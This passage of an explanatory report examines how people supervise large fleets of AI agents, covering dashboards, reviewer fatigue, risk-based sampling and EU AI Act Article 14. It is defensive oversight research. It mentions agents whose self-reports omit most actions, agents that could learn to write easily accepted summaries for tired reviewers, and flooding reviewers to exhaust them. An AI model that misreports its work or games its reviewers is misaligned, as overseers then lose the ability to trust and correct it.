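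Those numbers are close to those of a real case. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it in 88 hours. They worked "largely autonomously", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

The length of the logs is an assumption, and a very low one. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's own figures for the Navier–Stokes work: 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. The messages would be a bigger job than the 10,000 logs even if they averaged only 80 words, as in the Magentic-One log. At a rough 0.75 words per token, reading everything the agents generated would take more people than many cities have:

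| What people read | Words | Hours of reading | Readers needed for 88 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7,230-word log per agent | 72 million | 5,000 | 57 |
| 2.7 million messages of 80 words | 216 million | 15,000 | 170 |
| All 130 billion output tokens | 98 billion | 6.8 million | 77,000 |

Nobody had to read all this to trust the answer, because a computer could check the proof. Writing the proof in checkable form and verifying it took another 17 hours. Most agent work can't be checked this way, and even a perfect check of the result doesn't show how the agents reached it. For example, checking the proof can't show whether the models used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough, a question Smithsonian Magazine raises. OpenAI denies that they did.

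Supervisors could read the agents' own reports instead of the logs, but the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned only about one action in eleven. Supervisors could also start with groups of agents. OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that would lead to a proof and others versions that would lead to a disproof, so a display could show each group's progress before any single agent's. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) forecasts that oversight will scale in a similar way, with people reviewing groups of cases afterwards or setting limits beforehand. The forecast does not establish how many errors people would miss.

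### Displays of a whole collection

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, present charts for supervising a research system that wrote more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours. They analysed the first 103, along with an automated reviewer's scores and comments. One chart links weaknesses that the reviewer often mentioned together, such as poor comparisons and missing statistics. Other charts show how topics and weaknesses changed over time.

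These charts could reveal a fault that every paper shares, which small multiples would hide. If all the papers lacked a proper comparison and the automated reviewer detected this, "weak comparison" would become the largest node in the network of weaknesses.

Another chart helps people choose which papers to read. It plots each paper's review score against its novelty, which is the average of 1 ÷ (keyword frequency) over the paper's keywords. A keyword that occurs once scores 1, and one that occurs 50 times scores 0.02. Lines at the two medians divide the chart into quarters, and papers with high scores on both measures are the first candidates for expert review.

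This is a sensible way to find promising papers but a poor way to find bad ones. A median line splits the papers in half regardless of quality, and 75.7% of the scores fell between 5 and 6, so small differences may decide where a paper lands. A well-written paper with a false result and common keywords could score highly and be grouped with the competent but unexciting work that readers are likely to skip. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that mistakes in the papers and in the automated reviews can compound. They report a case study but no evaluation by subject experts, so it isn't known whether the charts help people pick the right papers.

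Fleet dashboards cover many agents across an organization. GitLab has one in beta called the AI Governance Dashboard. Three tiles at the top count the agents that ran, the sessions they started and the tool calls they made over the past 7 or 30 days, with the trend for each. Below them, managers can see which projects had the most activity and whether developers are using approved agents. For GitLab's own agents, an auditor can open a session to see the developer's prompt, the model, the tools it called and the project it changed.

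This helps with accountability, because a manager can find an unapproved agent or discover who started a session that caused damage. A sudden rise in tool calls might also reveal an agent stuck in a loop, though it could equally reflect a busy week. The counts don't measure whether the work was right. The payroll run used the wrong thresholds, but it would add one session, two agents and a few tool calls to the totals, just as a correct run would.

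The dashboard is also not always up to date. It receives sessions from Cursor and Codex, two of the outside coding agents it supports, every 30 minutes, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to stop an agent from sending an email.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a dashboard for one developer coordinating several coding agents. Its evaluation includes participants' ratings of how efficiently they felt they worked and whether they noticed when an agent needed them. The second rating is hard to interpret because people don't know about the times they failed to notice.

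### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

All these displays assume an alert reader. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent systems gradually deprive people of the alertness and skill that oversight needs. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and be willing to question it.
2. Agents take over the work that keeps this knowledge fresh and leave people with a stream of approval requests, which they soon begin to approve out of habit.
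3. The better the agent becomes, the less practice people have for the rare occasion when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.
4. If developers then train agents on people's approvals, agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

The second step is the best supported, because developers and AI companies often complain of approval fatigue. The fourth step is a warning about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the loss of skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, people's own reports and early research on AI-assisted writing, so it remains unclear how quickly people who oversee agents lose skill.

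*Looks Fine to Me* offers a small test of two parts of the argument. Skill clearly mattered, as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants with more experience of agentic tools did no better or worse. The study found no sign of a slow decline, though a single session with 36 people can't rule one out.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that tools and more transparency will solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and no interface can cure a reviewer's exhaustion. The experiments on persuasive explanations support the concern about trust. Their proposed remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating people between tasks, and barring people from approving work they would benefit from.

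They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This seems the most valuable of their ideas for anyone choosing a display, because it would measure the hit rate during real work, where most missed errors go undiscovered. They point out that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could misuse the results.

### Reviewing by risk

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people need to review only a sample chosen by risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing, but high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several sources now favour matching oversight to the length and stakes of the task, partly because constant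 approval requests no longer work as a check.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer as someone who tires and has limited capacity, and concludes that sending them too many actions for review can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Mitchell and colleagues would agree with much of the reply, since they also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it.

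The difficulty is knowing which runs are risky. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty, and reviewers have 100 hours, enough for 200 logs of 30 minutes each. An automatic score marks 1,000 runs as risky, and these include 60 of the faulty ones. Suppose also that reviewers catch 39% of the faults they read, borrowing the figure for silent defects:

| Runs reviewed | Faulty runs among them | Faults caught |
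|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 2 | 0.8 |
| 200 marked as risky | 12 | 4.7 |
| 150 marked as risky, 50 others | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Sampling by risk catches six times as many faults as sampling at random, but it still misses more than 95 of the 100. It is therefore much easier to justify when the risk score reflects possible harm. Missing 95 clumsy summaries may be acceptable if the few faults caught are unauthorized payments.

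Reviewing some unmarked runs means catching about one fewer fault in this example, but it is worth doing. If the score missed many faults, and a tenth of the unmarked runs were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain about five of them. Without the sample, nobody would find out. The payroll run would probably be unmarked, since nothing about its tools or timing looks dangerous.

Speed matters more when supervising many runs than when reviewing a single one. If a display cut review time by the same proportion as AgentGUI did for factual questions, from 145 seconds to 90, the same 100 hours would cover about 320 risky runs instead of 200. At the same hit rate, reviewers would catch 7.5 faults instead of 4.7. A display can therefore improve oversight of a large fleet without making reviewers more accurate, provided they spend the time saved on more runs and don't become less careful with each one.

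The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* informally adjusted how closely they watched agents according to the risk and complexity of the task, but also according to their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. Actions are no safer when people are in a hurry, and a written rule about what needs review would at least still apply then.

How much to review remains an open question, particularly when one person supervises many agents. Reviewers may also fall behind without anyone noticing, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation." The paper warns that this can start long before a failure reveals it. A fleet dashboard could make it visible by showing how many runs people have opened and how long they spent on each, next to the number of runs completed.

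### What Article 14 requires

European law will require some of this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires developers to build them, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
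- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems with listed uses such as hiring. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, so developers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. Even then, it won't apply to most coding agents, because the duties depend on what a system is used for.

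Article 14 doesn't require any particular display or set a minimum hit rate. A trace viewer with a stop button could meet much of the article's list on paper even if its users missed most of the silent faults. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. Reversing an agent's output is also harder than reversing a recommendation, because the agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email that no interface can recall.

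The article leaves room for reviewing by risk, because it requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A company that reviewed every rejected job applicant but only a sample of routine scheduling messages could reasonably argue that it had followed that principle. Its argument would be stronger if it also planted a few errors and could show how many its reviewers caught.
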